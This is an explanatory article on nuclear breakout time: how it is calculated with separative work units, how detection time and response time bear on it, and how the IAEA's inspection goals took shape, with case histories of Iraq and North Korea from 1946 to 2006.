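# Nuclear breakout time and the effort to lengthen it, from 1946 to 2026, with its use as a model for AI

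## What breakout time measures and how it is calculated

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to make a nuclear bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb. Governments use it to measure how long other states would have, in principle, to notice and act. The term comes up most often in discussions of Iran, whose 2015 nuclear deal with six powers aimed at a breakout time of about a year. The worry behind it goes back to the first plans for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Since then governments have tried to lengthen breakout time with export controls, inspections, sabotage, diplomacy and air strikes. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have used the idea to ask how long an actor would need to get from permitted AI systems to a dangerous capability.

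### Why the material is the slow step

A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, a substance whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. In practice, this means uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Gary Samore writes in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (2022) that producing enough of either is the hardest technical part of the project for most countries. Outsiders can also measure this part best, because inspectors can weigh uranium and count the machines that enrich it, but cannot easily measure what weapon designers have learned.

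Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235. The rest is almost all U-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions, so chemistry cannot separate the two. Enrichment raises the share of U-235 to 3–5% for most reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons.

Most enrichment today relies on the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium. The physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives the speed as 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The spin drives the slightly heavier molecules, those containing U-238, toward the wall and leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in U-235. One pass enriches the gas very little, so operators link machines into cascades (about 170 machines each in Iran's case), in which every machine sends its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before.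 The enriched gas that leaves the cascade is called the product, and the depleted gas, which still holds some U-235, is called the waste or "tails". Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and the main difference is how the machines are connected.

Breakout time is calculated differently for plutonium. In a reactor, U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days, and a reprocessing plant must then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. The plutonium estimate depends on how many kilograms the reactor yields in a year and whether a reprocessing plant exists, not on centrifuge capacity. According to Samore, the reactor that Iran was building at Arak could have yielded enough for one or two weapons a year in its original design. The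 time is much shorter if a state already has the spent fuel and every plant it needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, allows one to three months for turning plutonium in spent fuel into finished metal components. Published breakout times for Iran cover only uranium. Iran has no reprocessing plant, and Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) adds that analysts left plutonium out of the pre-deal calculation because the Arak reactor was unfinished.

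### Three clocks

Breakout time is the time a state needs, after deciding to make a bomb, to acquire enough weapons-grade material for one. Estimates usually assume that the state races to produce the material at declared plants, which inspectors visit. Samore instead counts from the start of weapons-grade uranium production, which excludes any weeks spent preparing the plant. In the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, Simon Henderson notes that the word also has a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

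Sneak-out means making the material at secret sites, and the time it takes includes building them. Samore expects that Iran would need years to complete a hidden enrichment plant before it could start enriching there. A state could also mix the two routes. Olli Heinonen, writing for the Washington Institute in 2015, described a case in which Iran makes low-enriched uranium at a known plant and takes it to a smaller undeclared one for the last stage. Most of the enrichment work would be done before the uranium reached the secret plant, but inspectors might notice that the diverted material was missing. The standard breakout figure covers neither case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the US government's one-year estimate was an incomplete measure of what Iran could do because it assumed the use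 of declared facilities.

Weaponization time is the additional time needed to convert the gas to metal, shape it, and make and assemble the rest of a working device. Estimates of it are much less precise than estimates of breakout time. Holdren gives a range of a month to a year, while Samore gives a year or two. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months", without explaining his assumptions.

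Adding weaponization time to breakout time can overstate the total. Much of the weaponization work does not require weapons-grade material, so a state can do it while the centrifuges run, and the total then approaches the longer of the two times. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the 2015 negotiations ended, US intelligence estimated that weaponization would take a year. Breakout under the deal would also take a year, but the estimated total was about one year because the estimate assumed that the two would run in parallel. By the spring of 2022, US officials estimated that breakout would take as little as a week and weaponization still about a year. On those figures, breakout time had fallen about fiftyfold, but the total time to a bomb had hardly changed.

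The overlap is limited because the last steps cannot start without the material. The IAEA estimates that converting highly enriched uranium from a compound, such as the centrifuge gas, into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, not including assembly. This estimate assumes that every facility exists, the state has rehearsed the process, and the non-nuclear components are ready and tested.

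News reports often confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a weapon. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) drew on an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank. The assessment gave 12 days as the time to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a weapon, not to build one. In March 2026 President Trump suggested that Iran had been "two weeks to four weeks" from a nuclear weapon. Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026) traced the likely source of the figure to the enrichment step alone, which would have taken weeks in a fully working Iranian complex. The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-intel, atomic chiefs* describes a middle estimate that allows five months for enrichment and another three to seven for weaponization, partly in parallel. Its total is not comparable with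 a breakout time of a few weeks, which covers enrichment alone.

### The formula

The target amount in the calculation is, by convention, the IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of contained U-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. At 90% enrichment, 27.8 kg of uranium (25 / 0.9) contains 25 kg of U-235.

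The significant quantity includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. The IAEA uses it to plan inspections, which it tries to make often enough that nobody can divert one significant quantity between visits. People often mistake it for the least material a bomb requires, or for a critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. George Moore (2025) corrects the first error in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and the IAEA warns against the second in its own definition. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the choice of figure is partly a budget decision.

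The effort of enrichment has its own unit, the separative work unit or SWU. Jeremy Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces it to an unpublished wartime paper by Paul Dirac in 1941 and to work by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls the following year. (Bernstein, a physicist, had looked the unit up online and found the definition incomprehensible.) It rests on a value function, where x is the share of U-235 in a batch:

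V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V(x) is zero for an even mixture and rises toward both ends, toward nearly pure U-238 as well as toward nearly pure U-235. It measures how well sorted a kilogram is. A plant takes in feed and puts out two streams that are, taken together, better sorted, and the separative work is the gain:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and xp, xw and xf are their enrichment levels. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and U-235, so F = P + W and F = P (xp − xw) / (xf − xw).

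A single centrifuge shifts the enrichment of a batch by an amount roughly proportional to x(1 − x), so the shift is largest for an even mixture and close to zero for a very dilute one. V(x) is chosen so that its second derivative, 1/(x(1 − x))², cancels this effect exactly. A machine therefore does the same amount of separative work per year whatever the enrichment of the gas it receives, and analysts can give it one rating. Iran's oldest model delivers about 1 SWU a year and its newest 6 to 10, by Holdren's figures, compared with about 50 for a modern commercial machine.

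The breakout time follows:

breakout time = SWU needed / SWU per year + set-up time

### From natural uranium and from 60% material

Making one significant quantity, 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% U-235, from natural uranium (0.711% U-235) with waste at 0.3% requires 6,062 kg of feed and leaves 6,035 kg of waste. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU.

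If the plant starts with uranium already enriched to 60% and its waste leaves at 20%, it needs 48.6 kg of feed and produces 20.8 kg of waste. V is 0.081 for the feed and 0.832 for the waste, so the sum is 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU.

The drop from 5,360 to 62 looks like a trick until one counts atoms. In natural uranium each atom of U-235 comes with about 140 atoms of U-238. At 60% it comes with two-thirds of one, and at 90% with a ninth. Nearly all the unwanted atoms have gone before the material reaches 60%. In separative work, making a kilogram of 60% uranium from natural uranium takes about 125 SWU, so the 48.6 kg of feed already embodies some 6,100. The last 62 are 1% of the whole. (The total exceeds 5,360 because the 20% waste carries about 800 SWU of earlier work away with it.)

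Robert Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, reached the same share from IAEA data on the 440.9 kg of 60% uranium that Iran held in June 2025. Making it took about 55,330 SWU, and enriching all of it to 90% would take another 564. This would yield nine significant quantities, each requiring about 62 more SWU. Holdren puts the remaining work at 3% of the total because he assumes a 93% product and waste at 0.3%.

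Goldston also estimates that a cascade of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges delivers 912 SWU a year. At that rate, it would take 25 days to deliver 62 SWU. The same cascade would need almost six years if it started from natural uranium.

The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, assuming no set-up time and the plant capacity in Henderson's worked example, 6,000 SWU a year. The rows at 0.4% waste match the per-kilogram figures that Henderson took from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin.

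| Feed | Waste | Feed needed (kg of uranium) | SWU needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,062 | 5,360 | 326 |
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.4% | 8,003 | 4,734 | 288 |
| 3.67% | 0.4% | 761 | 1,758 | 107 |
| 19.75% | 0.4% | 129 | 492 | 30 |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 | 126 | 8 |
| 60% | 20% | 49 | 62 | 4 |

Enriching natural uranium to 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, takes well over half of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon, so breakout estimates include stocks of reactor fuel. Civilian enrichment plants also have a large capacity compared with what a bomb requires. Holdren calculates that producing fuel for one big power reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year, which would yield 27 significant quantities even starting from natural uranium.

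### What moves the estimate

Breakout time is calculated with an exact formula from numbers that are partly guesses. Samore compares estimating it to predicting an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run.

Centrifuge performance is one of the guesses in a breakout calculation. Machines break, and imperfect connections make cascades less efficient. Henderson assumes in his calculation that nothing goes wrong, which he calls unlikely. The International Crisis Group complained that members of the US Congress paid too much attention to the number of centrifuges, when their type, their efficiency and the way operators connect them also matter. Holdren estimates that Iran's total capacity before the strikes of June 2025 was 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Enrichment would take two-fifths less time at the top of that range than at the bottom.

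Operators choose how much U-235 to leave in the waste. A state in a hurry with plenty of feed leaves a lot, because extracting more takes centrifuge time. With feed enriched to 60%, leaving the waste at 20% rather than 0.3% halves the work and requires only 7 kg more feed. An analyst who assumes that operators conserve feed will therefore overstate the breakout time of a state that has material to spare.

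The stock used as feed matters more than either, as the table shows, and it can change during a breakout. In August 2022, Samore estimated that Iran would need a few weeks to produce enough uranium for a first weapon, starting from its 60% stock, and a few months for a second, because the 60% material would have run out by then and the plant would have to use 20% material. Breakout time also depends on whether the stock can be recovered. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch estimated that once Iran had set up sites and installed cascades, it would need less than a month if most of the material and some centrifuges were recoverable, and several years if little or nothing was.

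Set-up time covers whatever must happen before enrichment to 90% can begin, from reconnecting a cascade to building a new hall. It hardly mattered when the feed was natural uranium, since adding two weeks to eleven months makes little difference. With 60% feed, it can be most of the breakout time. Dividing 62 SWU by Holdren's lower figure of 60,000 SWU a year gives nine hours, but nobody offers that as a serious estimate for Iran. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". The difference comes from practical limits that the SWU formula leaves out, such as how many cascades can take 60% feed and how fast.

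Breakout estimates also depend on how much material the analyst counts. Samore uses 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains a tenth less uranium-235 than a significant quantity. Some sources give masses of uranium and others masses of uranium hexafluoride, which weighs about 50% more for the same uranium content. Estimates differ more when an analyst counts several bombs. Early in 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Iran could turn its 60% stock into 174 kg of weapon-grade uranium in three weeks at a single plant, enough for seven weapons at 25 kg each. A state that wants a deterrent may well wait until it has enough for several bombs, since testing its only bomb would leave it with none. For such a state, the time to the first significant quantity understates how long it would be exposed, and a large stock of 60% material shortens that exposure.

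### When a breakout time gives useful warning

Other governments can use a breakout time only if they learn of the attempt before it succeeds and still have time to act. The condition is:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time here is the time between the start of the violation and its discovery. Response time is the time governments need to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out, whether that means sanctions, an ultimatum or an attack. The response window is breakout time minus detection time.

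Breakout time by itself can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a state has a breakout time of 90 days, that inspectors would discover a violation within 10, and that other governments need 70 to respond. The response window is 80 days, 10 more than they need. Now suppose that the state gives up half its centrifuges, which doubles the breakout time to 180 days, but also restricts inspections, so that discovery takes 120. The window shrinks to 60 days, and the response comes 10 days too late even though the breakout time has doubled. Lengthening the breakout time adds to the response window only if it adds more days than are lost to slower detection. If a secret plant is never discovered, other governments get no warning, however slowly it works.

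There is good reason to set the deadline at 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium and treat the time needed to build a weapon as a margin. Samore sees a period of vulnerability during weaponization, when the attempt is public, no arsenal yet protects the state, and others could act. But he also expects that Iran would immediately move the material out of the enrichment plant to a place it hoped to keep secret. A few dozen kilograms of uranium would then be harder to target than a centrifuge hall, which is large and fixed.

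The IAEA uses "detection time" differently, to mean the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, and plans the frequency of its inspections around it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the rule that this time should roughly match the conversion time, which is one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in compound form and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. This leaves other governments very little time to respond. If inspectors discover a diversion only at the end of the allowed period, the state could already have finished the metal components and have only to assemble the device.

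## Inspections meant to give timely warning, 1946 to 2006

### Danger signals in 1946

The first detailed plan for controlling atomic energy treated warning as a requirement. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which gave most of the work to five consultants. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Two months later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, listed the features that any adequate plan would need. One was a set of unambiguous danger signals, which had to "flash early enough" for other nations to act, alone or together. The report set this condition for useful warning without giving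 a number for the time needed.

The consultants first tried to meet the condition with inspection, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail as long as nations ran their own plants. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve largely the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge the operator's intent. Guarding against diversion at one gaseous-diffusion plant, an early type of enrichment plant, would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work. They also expected an agency that did no research of its own to fall behind, since its staff could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

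They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever reason its owner gave. This would shorten detection time, because inspectors can notice a prohibited operation much more easily than they can work out whether a violation is taking place at a lawful one.

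The Authority would also spread its plants among the nations, keep stocks small and, where it could, "denature" them by mixing in isotopes that would make the material unsuitable for explosives. A state that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. In the policy chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants estimated that a year or more would pass between a seizure and the production of enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. A state that diverted a power reactor's denatured fuel might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Both figures measure the time to finished weapons, and the first measures the time to a militarily important number of them, so neither is a breakout time in the later sense. The consultants had in mind a war between great powers, in which one bomb would have made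 little difference.

The longer figure depended on denaturing, which soon came into doubt. In a press release of 9 April 1946, the State Department announced that General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, had convened scientists to examine how much safety denaturing offered. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later recounted that the scientists thought denatured plutonium could still be used in a weapon, though a much less effective one, and that even this judgment proved too reassuring.

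Acheson's committee estimated that if the United States disclosed the information needed for negotiations, a nation capable of building atomic weapons within five years might save as much as a year. The United States presented a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviets, who had spies inside the American project, tested their first bomb in August 1949. Governments fell back on the system that Barnard and colleagues had considered unworkable, in which nations own the plants and inspectors check them.

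### What happens after detection

In 1961, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, much of the argument was about how well instruments could detect a violation. Fred Iklé, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked in *After Detection* (1961) what governments would do once they had detected one. He pointed out that a government tempted to cheat cares about discovery only because of what may follow. It can dispute the evidence, offer explanations and wait. The governments that would have to rearm, impose sanctions or fight have their own reasons to doubt the inspectors' findings. Detection therefore deters a government from cheating only if that government expects the response to hurt it more than the violation helps it.

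Iklé's argument matters for breakout time because response time has no upper limit. If governments will not act, lengthening the breakout time does not help. Engineers can estimate the other terms in the condition, but response time depends on the politics of the day, and a treaty can do little to set it in advance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, contains one fixed period. A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice. This provides some minimum warning when a state leaves openly. However, the notice does not oblige the state to stop anything that the treaty allows, and it can keep its reactors, fuel and laboratories. A state that already had separated plutonium could spend the three months preparing and then need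 only days or weeks more to make a weapon.

Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues examined this kind of legal approach to the bomb in a long 1976 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He condensed the case that year in an article, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", which Zarate and Sokolski reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). He warned that within ten years or so many countries could come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly breaking their agreements. Inspectors check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material, but these countries would not need to divert any to get that close. They could separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, or import highly enriched uranium for research, and store the material under safeguards until they wanted it.

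Wohlstetter argued that under the export rules of 1976, a state without nuclear weapons could legally come closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States was in the spring of 1947. At that time the world regarded the United States as the nuclear power, but its plutonium bombs were disassembled in crates and it had no skilled teams to put them together. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States shipped 2,710 kg of highly enriched uranium and 349 kg of separated plutonium to West Germany, and smaller amounts to Japan. He estimated its total exports of highly enriched uranium at about five tons, perhaps enough for 300 bombs.

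He drew two conclusions from this. The first was that safeguards are meant to give timely warning, so they cannot effectively protect material that is only days or weeks from use in a bomb. More inspectors or more signatures on the NPT would not help, because the rules themselves allowed states to hold such material. The second was that a state can accumulate material before it decides to build a weapon. Breakout time runs from that decision, but by then the state may already have done most of the work legally.

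Wohlstetter knew that earlier forecasts of rapid spread had failed. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had claimed in 1960 that a dozen or more states could have the bomb in about six years, but only three more countries tested one in the 22 years after Britain did. Wohlstetter thought the forecasters had gone wrong by ignoring incentives and assuming that any country able to build a bomb would do so. His own figures need similar caution, because they described what countries could do if existing plans went ahead, and many of the plants he worried about never opened.

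### How the IAEA turned warning into deadlines

The IAEA cannot plan inspections around a phrase like "timely warning", so it converted the phrase into deadlines. It starts from the conversion time of each material and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity. The standard values are:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
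| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same in fresh, pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals allow more time than the principle behind them. A fully prepared state that starts with metal could finish the parts in ten days, and inspectors could meet their goal and still not notice for another three weeks. For fresh compounds, the goal is longer than even the highest estimate of the conversion time. The response window is negative in both cases. The IAEA can reply that few states are as well prepared as its conversion times assume. Inspections that meet its goals therefore give timely warning of an ordinary state's attempt, but perhaps not of a well-prepared state's.

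The yearly goal for low-enriched uranium has a similar weakness when a state owns an enrichment plant. The 6,000-SWU plant in Henderson's example would need only about 107 days if it started with uranium enriched to 3.67%. Inspectors therefore visit enrichment plants far more often than once a year.

The think tank FDD (2017) describes the inspection goal as having two parts. The quantity part concerns whether a significant quantity of nuclear material has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year, and the timeliness part concerns abrupt diversion within the year. In practice the IAEA gives more weight to the quantity part, which matters more when it concludes whether a state has diverted material. Missing a goal is not in itself evidence of diversion, and a missed deadline raises no alarm because the inspectors may simply have been late.

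Inspectors and their member states have never agreed on how quickly inspections need to detect diversion. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) found disagreement about what timeliness meant and whether the agency should focus on faster detection or more sensitive measurements. (Jennekens worked at the IAEA.) They observed that many member states increasingly wanted assurance that nobody had diverted nuclear material, rather than deterrence through the risk of early discovery. A system built for assurance can be slow, since an annual audit reassures almost as well as a monthly one. Iraq would soon test whether such a system could stop a determined government.

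### Iraq, 1979 to 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the mid-1970s it bought Osirak, a large research reactor that was to run on uranium enriched to 93%, from France. Israel feared that Iraq would make plutonium in the reactor or take its fuel for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started up.

Scholars still dispute whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it did some of both. Using Iraqi sources, she concluded that before 1981 Iraq had no real weapons program and was only drifting toward the option of building a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. After the strike, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention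 and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. This route was slower and harder, but Iraq pursued it with far more money and people, and without outside monitoring.

Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots and later Israel's head of military intelligence, defended the strike in 2012 by arguing that Iraq's program never fully resumed. Others doubt that the attack was what made Iraq want a bomb. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that before 1981 Saddam was privately discussing how an Arab bomb could neutralize Israel's and make a conventional war possible.

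Some evidence also suggests that Iraq's enrichment route predates the strike. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how an Iraqi engineer came to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1979 and asked detailed questions about a very large magnet. André Gsponer, who worked there, guessed that Iraq was interested in calutrons, which use magnets to separate uranium isotopes and which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. According to the paper, Jafar had sent the engineer. The paper is a polemic against Western governments, and Gsponer was himself involved in the events. The visit also doesn't show that Iraq had an enrichment program at the time, and the physicist who answered the questions recalled giving nothing beyond the published literature. Still, the account fits badly with a simple story in which bombing turned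 a peaceful country toward secret enrichment.

Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict seems the best supported, though Iraq's ambition to build a bomb predated the strike. The attack removed one route to a bomb and probably added years to Iraq's breakout time. It also moved the effort from a reactor where many foreigners were present to buildings that no foreigner visited. If war had not intervened, other governments might well have had less warning of a bomb from the secret program than of one from Osirak.

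The extent of the secret effort became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than the NPT provides. In June 1991 an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of equipment, and in July Iraq admitted that it had been building calutrons. It had also been working on centrifuges, with help from foreign suppliers. The two programs had produced only small amounts of enriched uranium, well short of what a bomb requires. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors came twice a year to count reactor fuel. They had the right to check the material that Iraq declared, but the secret work was in other buildings.

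Iraq had meanwhile tried something much closer to the kind of breakout that the IAEA had set its deadlines to detect. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, the government ordered a crash program to build one bomb from the fuel of its research reactors. France and the Soviet Union had supplied this fuel, enriched to 93% and 80% respectively, and all of it was under safeguards. It contained somewhat more than a significant quantity of uranium. Because the fuel was already highly enriched, Iraq could skip nearly all of the enrichment work, which takes up most of the time in most breakout estimates. It planned to recover the uranium chemically, enrich part of it a little further and have a weapon by about April 1991.

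Inspections might have come too late to expose this plan. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and found everything in place. Iraq held less than a significant quantity of fresh material, so the monthly schedule did not apply, and the next routine visit would have come about six months later. If Iraq had removed the fuel in December, the inspectors might have found it missing only after the April deadline. The international army already gathering in Saudi Arabia made an unusually fast response possible, but only if someone detected the removal.

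Weapons inspectors who later studied Iraq's plan thought that a working bomb by April 1991 was very unlikely. Iraq had barely started on the fuel when coalition aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991, and its weapon design was not ready. The material might have been ready before the weapon. The war over Kuwait stopped the attempt, though the governments fighting Iraq did not know the attempt existed. They learned of it in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the man who had ordered it, defected to Jordan, which made the detection time five years.

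Wohlstetter's warning had partly come true. Iraq got within reach of bomb material through legal imports and broke the rules only at the last stage.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. At Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, it had a small reactor that ran on natural uranium and a plant for separating plutonium from the spent fuel. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

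After Iraq, the IAEA was less willing to trust declarations. Its inspectors wiped surfaces in North Korea's plant and analyzed the traces. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so laboratories could estimate when it had been separated. The results pointed to several occasions between 1989 and 1991. The composition of the plutonium also did not match that of the waste, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, said it could be grams or kilograms. US intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

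The inspections succeeded in detecting the undeclared work, but only after North Korea had separated the material, and the response began badly. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold waste from that work. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Security Council only called on it to reconsider. On 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

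In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors take measurements they could have used to reconstruct its operating history. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, a little over three significant quantities. The United States sought sanctions and considered an air strike on Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and returned with an offer to negotiate, which led to the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea froze the reactor, the separation plant and the construction of two much larger reactors. In exchange, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was ready.

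The freeze lasted about eight years. In that time the small reactor, which could make roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, would have produced some 48 kg, or six significant quantities. The rods held another three. By common estimates, the two unfinished reactors would eventually have produced more than 200 kg a year, enough for at least 25 significant quantities, but North Korea never completed them. This was the agreement's most durable result, because the structures decayed while work was stopped.

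The freeze did little to lengthen North Korea's breakout time. North Korea kept the separation plant and the 8,000 rods, which were now in sealed canisters in a pond. In 2002, as in 1994, it could have plutonium for a bomb within months if it decided to break the agreement. The freeze mainly reduced detection time. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and had seals and cameras on the equipment, so they would know of any move there within hours or days. But they could not monitor other sites, and by the late 1990s North Korea was buying centrifuge technology abroad.

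The agreement collapsed over that second program. In October 2002 US officials confronted North Korea about enrichment. In November the oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT effective the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Other states disputed this, but could not make North Korea serve the notice again. Later that year it declared that it had finished separating the plutonium from the rods, and in January 2004 it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker the empty pond where the rods had been.

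North Korea's expulsion of inspectors was the kind of very clear warning that Barnard and colleagues had wanted, and it came months before the plutonium was ready. The IAEA reported the breach to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed it in April but could not agree on a statement. Starting in August, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas held talks, which produced a statement of principles in September 2005 but did not reverse the nuclear program. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device with a yield of less than a kiloton. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the program five days later, nearly four years after the inspectors had left.

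The delay was partly because North Korean artillery threatened Seoul, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and China opposed sanctions. North Korea might also already have had a bomb or two from the plutonium missing since 1992, in which case the best moment to act had passed a decade earlier. Six more months of breakout time would very likely have changed none of this. A comparable warning had led to a deal in 1994, when the United States was willing both to threaten a strike and to pay for a freeze. In 2003 it did neither with much conviction.

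Critics of the Agreed Framework say that it rewarded a violator and let it keep the rods. The second point is fair. Had the rods gone abroad in 1994, rather than at the later stage the agreement set, North Korea would have had to run the reactor for over a year to replace a single significant quantity of plutonium. But under the freeze, North Korea produced almost no new plutonium for eight years. Governments did not use those years to settle the dispute, and the promised reactors were far behind schedule when the agreement collapsed.

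### What the Additional Protocol added

In both countries, the most serious problems were at sites that inspectors had no routine right to inspect. The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, which North Korea then refused. In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement.

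A state with the protocol in force must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, certain exports, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places, and any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. They can take swipe samples there, which are hard to defeat because enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles behind. Under these terms, inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

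The protocol also changed what the IAEA tries to conclude. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) distinguish three approaches in the agency's history. At first the agency judged each facility separately. Around 2000 it began to integrate its old and new measures, and in 2004 it introduced a "State-level concept", under which it considers everything known about a country and concentrates on the most likely routes to a bomb. NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) still listed the transition to the State-level concept as incomplete.

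If the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in a state, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. A rule in the IAEA glossary, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes, then allows longer detection times there. The reasoning is that spent fuel is of little use to a government with no secret plant to process it. This makes sense if the conclusion is right, but if the agency has missed a secret plant, it will also be checking the fuel less often.

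Such conclusions take years to reach. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists 137 states with both agreements in force, of which 75 received the broader conclusion. For 61 others, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they also had undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for another 31 states, which had no protocol. For a large part of the world, the IAEA therefore still gives only the assurance that it gave about Iraq before 1991, though this does not mean that it suspects these states.

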